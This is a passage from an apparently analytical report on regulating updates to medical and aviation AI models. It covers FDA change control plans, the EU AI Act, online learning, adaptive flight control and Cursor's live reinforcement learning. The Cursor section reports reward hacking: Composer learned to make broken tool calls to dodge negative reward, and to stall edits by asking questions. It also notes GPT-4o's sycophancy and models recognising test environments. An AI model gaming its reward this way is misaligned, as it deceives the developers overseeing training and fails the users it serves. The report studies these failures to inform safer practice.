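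A plan can also distinguish global changes, which reach every device on the market, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or even patients. Releasing version 2 to both hospitals would be a global change, while leaving version 1 at hospital A and fine-tuning a separate copy for hospital B would be a local one. The separate copy would be similar to the site-specific models that Wu and colleagues recommended.

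Local changes multiply the work, however. Ten hospitals with three updates each would produce 30 versions, each needing its own test cases and monitoring. IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider how local and global changes interact. If the developer later improves the shared model, it has to decide whether hospital B's copy should get the improvement and whether the earlier local tests are still valid. IMDRF warns that some jurisdictions may not allow local changes.

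### The Fibresolve update

The American company IMVARIA has published a detailed account of an update to its product Fibresolve, made under an authorised plan. Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that resembles more than 200 other diseases. Patients with unclear scans may need a surgical biopsy, which can be dangerous. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared it with version 2.

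Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1's network with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). If these details are missing, the software uses version 1, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same endpoints as the original device, a sensitivity (detection rate) significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Both versions read the scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. This paired design removes the differences that would arise from testing each version on different people. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients:

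| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients detected, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. It also met the fixed endpoints.

The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. Since version 2 was right about six more patients than version 1, it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. The confidence intervals suggest that the new errors were one missed case of IPF and one false positive. The negative flip rate was therefore 0.7%, which is low compared with retrained image classifiers, presumably because version 2 still contains version 1's network.

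Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also report a paired significance test with a p-value of 1.00, but that test apparently compared how many patients each version flagged, and both flagged 63. Comparing the eight corrections with the two new errors gives a p-value of about 0.11. The improvement could still be due to chance, but the evidence for it is better than the published test implies.

The gain was smaller among the patients for whom doctors most need the software. Among 124 patients with thin-slice scans whose diagnosis was still unclear without a biopsy, version 2 detected 18 of the 32 with IPF, one more than version 1. In patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases.

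The non-inferiority margin was wide for a model with a sensitivity of 41%, because it would have allowed a fall to 31%. The fixed endpoint was stricter in practice. To show that its sensitivity was above 30% at the usual 5% error rate, version 2 had to detect at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than version 1 detected. A version with a true sensitivity of 35% would still have about one chance in five of detecting 33 or more.

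Later updates under the plan could lead to bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance that can occur even when every update passes its test. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the test in one place as a comparison with the originally authorised version and in another as a comparison with the prior version. These are the same for version 2 but will differ for version 3, when comparison with version 2 alone would allow a further loss. The fixed endpoints would limit the decline, but at a level well below current performance.

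The study that supported version 1's authorisation had already used these 300 patients. None of them had contributed to training, and reusing the test set once does little harm if the developers did not use its results to choose their design. The risk grows if they reuse it for versions 3 and 4. The test data were collected between 2005 and 2018, so the test cannot show how version 2 performs on today's patients and scanners.

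Fibresolve's update did not use operational data. The developers trained the new network on data from the same patients as version 1 and improved the software by changing its design and adding inputs. The case shows that a manufacturer can carry out a planned update and check it against criteria set in advance, but it provides no evidence on whether the same arrangement can handle the biased labels and feedback that come with learning from operational data.

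### Why few manufacturers have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices in FDA databases as authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, public documents reported a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They reported all four for 72%.

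These figures describe public reporting, so the FDA may have seen complete plans in the other cases. But hospitals that buy such a device cannot find out from the public record everything that its maker may change, or how. Of the notification plans, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, which a radiologist may never read. Only 33% used notices in the software, and 30% used written messages sent directly to users.

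Dabek and colleagues call the low use of these plans a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to barriers not yet identified. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience is a less likely explanation. There are several other possible explanations.

Timing partly explains the low use of these plans. The FDA authorised the first plan in this group only in the third quarter of 2023 and finalised its guidance at the end of 2024, when about two-thirds of the study period had passed. Many manufacturers had to prepare their submissions before they knew what the FDA would recommend. If this was the main obstacle, use should rise quickly among devices authorised from 2026 onwards.

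Another plausible reason is that a plan takes extra preparation and can delay a product's launch, as IMDRF acknowledges. It suggests submitting the plan later, with the first change to the device. A company that urgently needs its first sales may reasonably postpone the plan, so some of the 751 devices without one could still get one.

Manufacturers may also have little use for a plan. They have rarely reported retraining their devices and have more often added new prediction tasks, which may fall outside the original intended use. If so, even simple and cheap plans would not increase retraining much.

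Finally, a plan may permit too little. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, argue that makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee the changes they will want. Citing American experience, they add that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. The FDA seems unlikely to offer an easier route. It recently denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices from 510(k) review and reaffirmed these plans as its preferred way to manage changes, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*.

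These explanations are compatible, and the count of 43 plans is not enough to distinguish between them. A survey of manufacturers that considered a plan and decided against it would help. It would also help to know how many of the 43 plans manufacturers have used, because an authorised plan does not improve a device until someone carries out an update.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

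The EU's AI Act, which applies to many products besides medical devices, defines which changes require a new assessment rather than listing what a manufacturer may change. It calls these changes substantial modifications. Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

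Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, with an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to these systems that were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and recorded in the technical documentation. A model that the developer retrains once a year may not count as one that continues to learn. But planned changes fall outside the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23), so the developer could probably rely on that instead.

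The Act does not specify how detailed the planning must be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) lists this among the Act's unsettled questions. The developer of the X-ray model could write "we will retrain the model on new data", or could name the scanners, the amount of data and the lowest acceptable detection rate. The Act does not clearly rule out the shorter description, although only the longer one gives an assessor something to check.

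Khan and Saeed propose that, until there are standards, retraining should count as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. Taken literally, this could include an improvement from detecting 90% of collapsed lungs to detecting 93%. It would leave little room for the exemption, since developers retrain models to change their performance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper from a Brussels research centre, gives a broader interpretation, in which performance changes can be exempt if the provider anticipated and assessed them and stays within the limits of the original risk assessment.

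This still leaves difficult cases. CERRE describes a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants and periodically retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE suggests that guidelines should offer general criteria, a classification of technical changes, and lists of examples that do and do not meet the criteria. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

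CERRE also points out that a provider can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. A broad scope makes later updates easier. In the United States, the FDA would review such a choice. In the EU, Article 43 lets providers of many high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to decide beforehand whether the plan for future changes is specific enough. However, most high-risk medical devices need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against the law.

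CERRE cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a new assessment does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This allowance is the legal counterpart of transfer assurance and has the same weakness for neural networks, because developers often cannot tell which outputs retraining will affect.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

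This transition could discourage updates to the model. Suppose the developer sells the X-ray model to private hospitals before August 2028. If the model stays locked, the developer can continue to sell updates to the manual and the user interface without taking on the new duties. If a retrained version counts as a significant change in design, all the duties apply. A developer might then keep an outdated model in service to avoid them, even when an update would be safer for patients.

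Freyer and colleagues report that manufacturers in Europe often sell medical devices with a fixed model because an update may require a new assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to EU medical device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but want further guidance on software changes outside an agreed plan, including when they should lead to reassessment. The proposal was still going through the legislative process when they wrote.

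### Updates that affect other companies' systems

A plan normally covers one manufacturer's device, but hospitals connect devices from several manufacturers. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems. System A estimates the risk of complications before an operation. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and system C uses it to set the alarm threshold for patients recovering on the ward. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

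Suppose the maker of system A recalibrates it under an authorised plan and it becomes more accurate. Its risk estimate for one patient falls from 12% to 8% (invented figures). If system C uses a stricter alarm threshold for patients above 10%, this patient now gets a looser one, although neither the patient nor system C has changed. The new estimate may be correct, but the maker of system C chose and tested the 10% cutoff with the old estimates.

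The update to system A would probably not count as a substantial modification, and nobody has modified system C. Each manufacturer could therefore follow its own plan while the combination became less safe. A better plan for system A would list the known users of its output and require the manufacturer to notify them in advance, and it could also require a joint test before release. These measures would not protect a hospital that had connected another system without telling the manufacturer.

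The opposite problem arises when a manufacturer builds its device on another company's foundation model, a large model that many products use for different tasks. Khan and Saeed describe a system that advises patients how urgently they need care. When the supplier retrains the underlying model, the system begins to rank patients differently, although its manufacturer has changed nothing. They interpret this as a substantial modification under the AI Act. They recommend retesting the system, reverting to the last validated version in the meantime and notifying the hospitals.

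That remedy works only if the old version is still available. The manufacturer needs a contract that guarantees advance notice of changes and access to the old model for long enough to test the new one. Khan and Saeed warn that a foundation model supplier may not provide the documents the manufacturer needs, and that the manufacturer may have no contractual way to force it to. A small maker of medical software may have little bargaining power with a supplier that has millions of other customers.

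A manufacturer could include replacing the foundation model in its plan and specify the tests that any replacement must pass. But it would know little about the replacement when it wrote the plan. The supplier might have used different training data, added new abilities or trained the model on some of the test questions. Tests chosen to catch the old model's errors might miss the new one's. Regulators were still working on such cases in 2026. In August, the FDA addressed updates to third-party foundation models in a discussion paper on generative AI devices, and in September a British commission made recommendations on changing models.

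### Approving a procedure instead of each version

When a regulator authorises an update plan, it approves a rule for accepting model versions that do not exist yet. Unlike the fixed manufacturing process for influenza vaccines, a fixed training procedure does not ensure that each new version will behave as expected. The safety of planned updates therefore depends mostly on the tests used to decide which versions to accept.

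Approving the procedure in advance lets the regulator consider the whole series of updates before it begins. By contrast, a reviewer who sees only version 5 may accept a small loss in performance without noticing that earlier reviewers accepted similar ones. If a plan allows ten updates, the regulator can offset the growing chance of a false approval by requiring a stricter test for each one, and it can also require a comparison with every version already approved. The manufacturer also has to commit to the criteria before it has spent money on a particular update and wants to release it.

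The drawback is that nobody can write a test for a harm they have not thought of. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and a plan written a year earlier would probably not have included one. A regulator's reviewer who examines each new version might think to ask a new question. A plan could preserve some of this opportunity by requiring experts to try out each version and letting them stop a release even if all the measurements look good.

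The regulator also has to examine where the test labels will come from. Suppose the protocol for the X-ray model took them from hospital records in which only flagged patients had received a confirming scan. Such records leave out most missed cases, so every update could pass a strict numerical threshold and still miss many cases. By approving the plan, the regulator would have accepted this mistake for every update in the series.

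Someone also has to notice when an approved version gets worse in use. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after release, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. A plan should therefore include its own monitoring, with limits that suspend the permission to update when a model crosses them. An expiry date would add a further safeguard by making the regulator re-examine the tests as well as the results. Feng and colleagues suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, which would fit well with an expiry date.

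Independent testing is harder to arrange. The manufacturer normally runs the planned tests itself and decides whether the new version has passed. An outside laboratory could keep a hidden test set and report only whether each version passed, which would also protect the test set from overuse. But this would cost money and bring back some of the delay the plan was meant to avoid.

A regulator can reasonably approve a procedure instead of each version when the changes are narrow, the important errors are measurable and someone can obtain reliable labels. Adding a new scanner to the X-ray model might qualify, but letting hospitals discharge patients based on its score would not, because the model's errors would have different consequences and the old tests would no longer be suitable. Even for the new scanner, the plan would save only the time the regulator needs for a new review. A hospital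 that sees five collapsed lungs a week would still take 50 weeks to supply the 250 test cases.

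## Models that keep learning while in use

An update made under a change plan can still be tested before release. In online learning, the parameters change during use, so the model running in the afternoon may differ from the one that passed a test that morning.

### Online learning, frequent releases and memory

A very simple online rule moves a parameter w halfway towards each new correct answer y:

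w ← w + 0.5 · (y − w).

Suppose two hospitals use copies of a model that start with w = 0, and each copy learns from one case with the answer 1 and one with the answer 0. If the 1 comes first, w rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. If the 1 comes second, w ends at 0.5, so the same two cases produce different models depending on their order. Hatherley points out that copies of a model diverge when they learn separately, so a doctor who works at two hospitals could get different diagnoses for identical patients. In a fleet of 1,000 units, there could be 1,000 different versions of the model by the end of the first day.

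To users, frequent releases can look like a model that keeps learning while in use. The developer collects feedback from all users, trains a new version, tests it and replaces the old one, perhaps several times a day. But the parameters stay fixed between releases, so there is always a definite version to test, even if there is little time to test it.

A locked model can also seem to learn because the software around it stores information. Suppose the X-ray software saves every case that a radiologist corrects and gives the model similar saved cases along with each new image. The same X-ray could then get a different score in March than in January, although no parameter has changed. Engineers can read these records and delete a wrong one, which they cannot do with something a network has learned. But the safety case has to cover what may enter the store, because a false correction takes effect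 immediately.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which calls a model "learned AI" if it is static in operation and "learning AI" if it continues to change while in use. A manufacturer may train learned AI further on operational data, but each new version needs its own assurance. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of learning AI, so assurance has to address the learning itself.

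### What to assure when there is no fixed version

One approach is to prove something about the learning rule that holds for any data. Suppose the X-ray model gives each image a score from 0 to 1, and only the alarm threshold adapts (all figures for the X-ray model are invented). After each confirmed collapsed lung, the software raises the threshold by 0.005 if the model found it and lowers it by 0.045 if the model missed it. After T cases with m misses, the threshold has moved by exactly

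0.05 · (0.1 · T − m).

The threshold can hardly leave the range from 0 to 1. At 0 the model flags every image, so the threshold can only rise, and above 1 it flags none, so the threshold can only fall. The threshold's net movement is therefore at most about 1.05, so after 1,000 cases the miss rate must be within about 2 percentage points of 10%, even if the scanners change every week. Statisticians have developed this idea as adaptive conformal inference.

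The guarantee covers only the overall miss rate among recorded cases. The rule could achieve a 10% miss rate by flagging nearly everyone, or while missing every patient in one small group. The guarantee also applies to the true miss rate only if every miss is recorded. If only a fifth of misses are recorded, as in the earlier example of selective labels, the threshold keeps rising until the recorded detection rate is 90%, when the true rate is 64%. Of 100 collapsed lungs, the model then detects 64 and misses 36. About 7 of those misses are recorded, so the records contain 71 cases, 64 of them detected. If the true detection rate was 90% at the start, learning has lowered it to 64% without violating the guarantee.

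Developers can also limit what learning may change. The certified parameter regions described earlier do this for parameters, but a limit on outputs is often simpler. Suppose version 1 stays locked, and an adaptive component may change each of its scores by at most 0.05. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, any image that version 1 scores at 0.55 or higher will still trigger the alarm, whatever the component has learned. If 84 of version 1's 90 detections had such scores, the combined system would find at least 84 of the same 100 collapsed lungs. But the limit also prevents the component from correcting large errors, such as a collapsed lung that version 1 scores at 0.3.

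In a Simplex architecture, engineers don't verify the learning component. They add a simpler controller that they can verify, and a monitor that decides when the simpler controller takes over. The monitor has to act early enough for that controller to keep the system safe. For example, if a learning program drives a car at 20 metres per second and a verified emergency brake can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If switching takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres, so the monitor must start the switch at least 50 metres before an obstacle. At 30 metres per second, the distance is 105 metres. The monitor also has to recognise the obstacle without relying on the learning component.

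The X-ray model has a simple fallback, which is for radiologists to read images in order of arrival. Software can switch to this fallback when the model crashes or an unfamiliar scanner appears, but not when the model overlooks a collapsed lung, because recognising that error would require a second model that reads X-rays better than the first.

Regular testing can supplement these methods. Diethe and colleagues proposed "progression testing", in which developers rerun tests as the data change, using a store of validation cases weighted towards recent ones. However, if a model learns from every case, each test result applies to a version of the model that further learning has already replaced.

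### Adaptive flight control

Since the 1950s, aircraft engineers have built controllers that adjust themselves in flight, the nearest engineering precedent for online learning. A flight controller measures an error, such as an unwanted tilt, and moves the control surfaces in proportion to it. The ratio of movement to error is called the gain. A gain that works in thin air can be far too high in dense air, where the same surface movement has a much stronger effect.

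A toy aircraft with a tilt of x degrees shows how adaptation works. Its tilt changes at the rate

(a − k) · x,

where a measures how strongly the aircraft tips further by itself and k is the gain. The tilt dies away if k is greater than a. Suppose k is 3 and damage raises a from 1 to 4. The aircraft is now unstable, and a fixed gain would let the tilt grow without limit. An adaptive controller can instead increase k at the rate x² per second. From a tilt of 1 degree, the aircraft tips to about 1.4 degrees while k rises to 4. The tilt then shrinks to zero, and k levels off at about 5.4.

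Engineers can prove that this works for any constant a. They choose a number c greater than a and define

V = x² + (k − c)².

The rate at which V changes is 2x · (a − k)x + 2(k − c)x², which simplifies to 2(a − c)x². This is negative whenever the aircraft is tilted. Because V never rises, neither the tilt nor the gain can grow without limit, and further analysis shows that the tilt goes to zero, even if nobody knows a in advance. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function.

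The proof assumes that a stays constant after the damage, that the controller measures the tilt exactly, and that the control surfaces respond instantly and without limit. Small departures from these assumptions can destabilise the aircraft. Suppose a measurement error of typically 0.1 degrees remains when the aircraft is level. The controller treats the error as tilt, so k keeps rising by about 0.01 per second. If the surfaces also respond a tenth of a second late, the aircraft oscillates more and more once k exceeds about 13, which would take roughly 13 minutes. Engineers can prevent this by capping k at 10, but the controller then cannot stabilise an aircraft whose damage raises a above 10.

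The third X-15, an American rocket plane, had an adaptive controller that kept its gain as high as possible by raising it until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then reducing it. The designers had no general proof of stability, but the aircraft had made 64 flights before 15 November 1967. That day an electrical disturbance degraded the controls, the pilot, Michael Adams, apparently misread an instrument, and the plane entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin, but a sustained oscillation then prevented the controller from lowering the gain as the air grew denser. The pitching became more violent until the plane broke apart, killing Adams.

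The adaptive controller was only one of several causes, and it may have worked well on the earlier flights. But 64 flights without such a loss are weak evidence about rare events. By the 3/n rule, they are consistent with a loss rate of almost 5% per flight, and none of them tested the controller after a high-speed spin.

In the 2000s NASA tested a more advanced system on a modified F-15 fighter. A small neural network adjusted its weights in flight and added corrections to another controller's commands. NASA froze one of the horizontal tail surfaces to simulate a failure, and pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network adapting. Adaptation generally improved control of pitch, but pilots also experienced a tendency towards roll oscillations that their own corrections reinforced. A proof about an aircraft and its controller does not cover a pilot who is adjusting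 to both. The flights were safe enough to attempt because pilots could switch off the experimental system and return to the aircraft's conventional controls.

Aircraft can often use gain scheduling instead of adaptive controllers. Engineers calculate suitable gains for many speeds and altitudes in advance, and the controller looks them up in flight. Its behaviour changes with conditions, but engineers can check the whole table beforehand. The X-ray developer could similarly test an alarm threshold for each type of scanner and let the software select the one that applies.

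The stability proofs rely on a structure that most neural networks lack. The F-15's network only multiplied fixed combinations of its inputs by weights and added the results. In a deep network, parameters in different layers multiply one another. If the output is w₁ · w₂ · x and the correct output is x, then weights of 1 and 1 are correct, and so are −1 and −1, but the weights halfway between them, 0 and 0, give an output of 0. Because there is no single correct setting, V cannot include a term for the distance to it. For networks with millions of parameters, engineers generally do not know any function that is sure to fall with each learning step, except under strong assumptions about the network and its data.

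An X-ray model also gets less feedback than a flight controller. The controller measures the tilt many times a second and can correct a mistake moments later, whereas the model reads each patient's image once, and the hospital may never learn that it missed a collapsed lung. Even a perfect stability proof would not give a hospital all the assurance it needs. In the example, the tilt disappeared when k stopped at 5.4, but other gains above 4 would have worked too. A network can likewise settle on parameters that suit every case so far but fail on the next kind of patient.

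### Training on live feedback at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, describes what may be the best-documented current practice of frequent release from live feedback. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it by reinforcement learning (RL). In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

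0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. If both models had equally many opportunities to make suggestions, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 · 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the new model mainly learned when not to make one.

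The training method requires frequent releases. It needs examples produced by the current model, and each training step changes the model, so Cursor has to put the new version into service to collect new examples. For Tab, releasing a version and gathering the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours. A three-month independent assessment of each version would leave such a method without the data it needs.

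Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks. Simulated training environments reproduce a computer fairly well, but not the person using it. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* also quotes Federico Cassano of Cursor as saying that the model can sometimes recognise a fake environment. This supports training on real use, but it also makes any release test run in simulation less reliable.

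*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release an improved version of Composer as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters, tests the new version on sets of tasks and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two measures, like the reward, are based on users' behaviour, the same kind of overlap as in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o.

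A release every five hours would mean about 1,750 versions a year, enough for bio-creep to cause a large decline. A loss of 0.02 percentage points per version, too small for any practical test to detect, would add up to 35 points over the year.

A fault in Composer's reward shows how live training can go wrong. Composer uses tools, for example to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples in which it had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.6, so a broken call, with a reward of 0, is better. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. The mistake resembles selective labels, since Cursor had removed the records that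 would have shown the failures.

The other fault was that Composer received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward gave the model no reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses containing edits fell. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

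Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more difficulty getting away with cheating in live training than in simulation, because real users want their tasks done and each attempt to exploit the reward serves as a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where users can often see that a task is unfinished. But the argument depends on the reward reflecting what users need, and the ratings that made GPT-4o flatter people did not reflect this. Users can also undo a bad edit to their code, but when a model overlooks a collapsed lung, the patient sends no message that would reveal the error.

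Cursor has shown that a company can retrain, test and release a large model within hours, but this is not evidence that a few hours of automated tests would be enough for a medical device or an aircraft.

### The positions of the aviation authorities

The FAA treats learning in operation as a research topic, but has not banned it outright. Its concerns include that such a system may adapt in a way that degrades its performance and makes it less safe than it was originally, or may learn something that is false or holds only in unusual circumstances. The FAA suggests that new regulations may be necessary, for example to require active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. By contrast, it expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although it still needs new methods for showing that such models comply.

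Data from service can reveal faults quickly, but a manufacturer can release new versions only as often as it can assure them. In the roadmap, the FAA therefore also asks for methods of assuring a revision with effort proportionate to the risk. To release updates on Cursor's schedule, a manufacturer would have to complete that work within five hours.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a firmer position. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Models are to learn offline, and manufacturers are to introduce updates through controlled and documented change processes. Monitoring in service is meant to detect declining performance and new risks. EASA told Halldale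 that it set such boundaries so that innovation could develop within manageable limits.

The restriction is part of a generally cautious approach. EASA's 2024 guidance initially excluded machine learning, even models that stay fixed, from the most safety-critical functions because experience was limited and some methods of showing compliance did not exist yet. The agency intends to revisit this limit as experience grows.

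In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft further guidance covering reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. Including reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight, because a developer can train a program this way in a simulator and lock it before use. The agency still needs a second proposal to connect its general framework to the existing aviation rules.

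Limits on access to data could also restrict learning. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that companies should use data generated by pilots only with the pilots' specific collective consent. A system that learned from every flight would need that consent to cover continuous use.

### When learning in use is worth the risk

The best argument for online learning is that waiting for an approved update also causes harm. Suppose new scanners at hospital A cut the model's detection rate for collapsed lungs from 90% to 70%, the hospital sees five cases a week, and an approved update takes 26 weeks. In that time, a locked model would miss 26 more cases than at the old rate. If online learning restored the old rate steadily over eight weeks, the model would miss 4 more than at the old rate.

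However, Dasari's favourable results for online learning depended on having the correct answers immediately. In eight weeks, hospital A would have at most 40 cases of collapsed lung to learn from, and its records would leave out many of the missed ones. The hospital could also stop using the scores on images from the new scanners, which would be quicker and safer than either kind of update.

Online learning can also adapt a model to local conditions. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and hospitals differ from one another at least as much as software companies do. However, a separate locked model for each hospital provides much of the same benefit.

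Locked versions let the developer reproduce an error, return to a known earlier version and tell users what has changed. Some of this is possible with online learning too. A network with 10 million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so saving a copy after each of 200 images a day would require 8 gigabytes of storage daily. Investigators could then establish which parameters had produced a particular score, but they could not tell from the copies whether the next state of the model was safe.

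Learning in use is much easier to justify for a damaged aircraft than for an X-ray model, because the aircraft may crash before anyone can approve an update. Its controller can also measure errors immediately, and engineers can set limits on a few of its gains and test a fallback. An X-ray model has little urgent need for updates and gets little immediate feedback, so the developer should generally keep its parameters locked.

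A small adaptive correction might still be reasonable. In the earlier crude model, healthy lungs at hospital A have a brightness of 0.4 and collapsed lungs 0.6, with an alarm threshold of 0.5. If a tenth of patients have a collapsed lung, the average is 0.42. Software could subtract any rise in the average from every image without knowing any diagnoses. This would work at hospital B, where all the images are brighter by 0.3. But if hospital A began to use its scanner mainly for emergencies and 70% of patients had a collapsed lung, the average would rise to 0.54. The software would subtract 0.12, and every collapsed lung would fall below the threshold. Limiting the correction to 0.05 would prevent this, but hospital B needs a correction of 0.3. The developer could set hospital B's correction in a tested release and then let the software adjust it by no more than 0.05.
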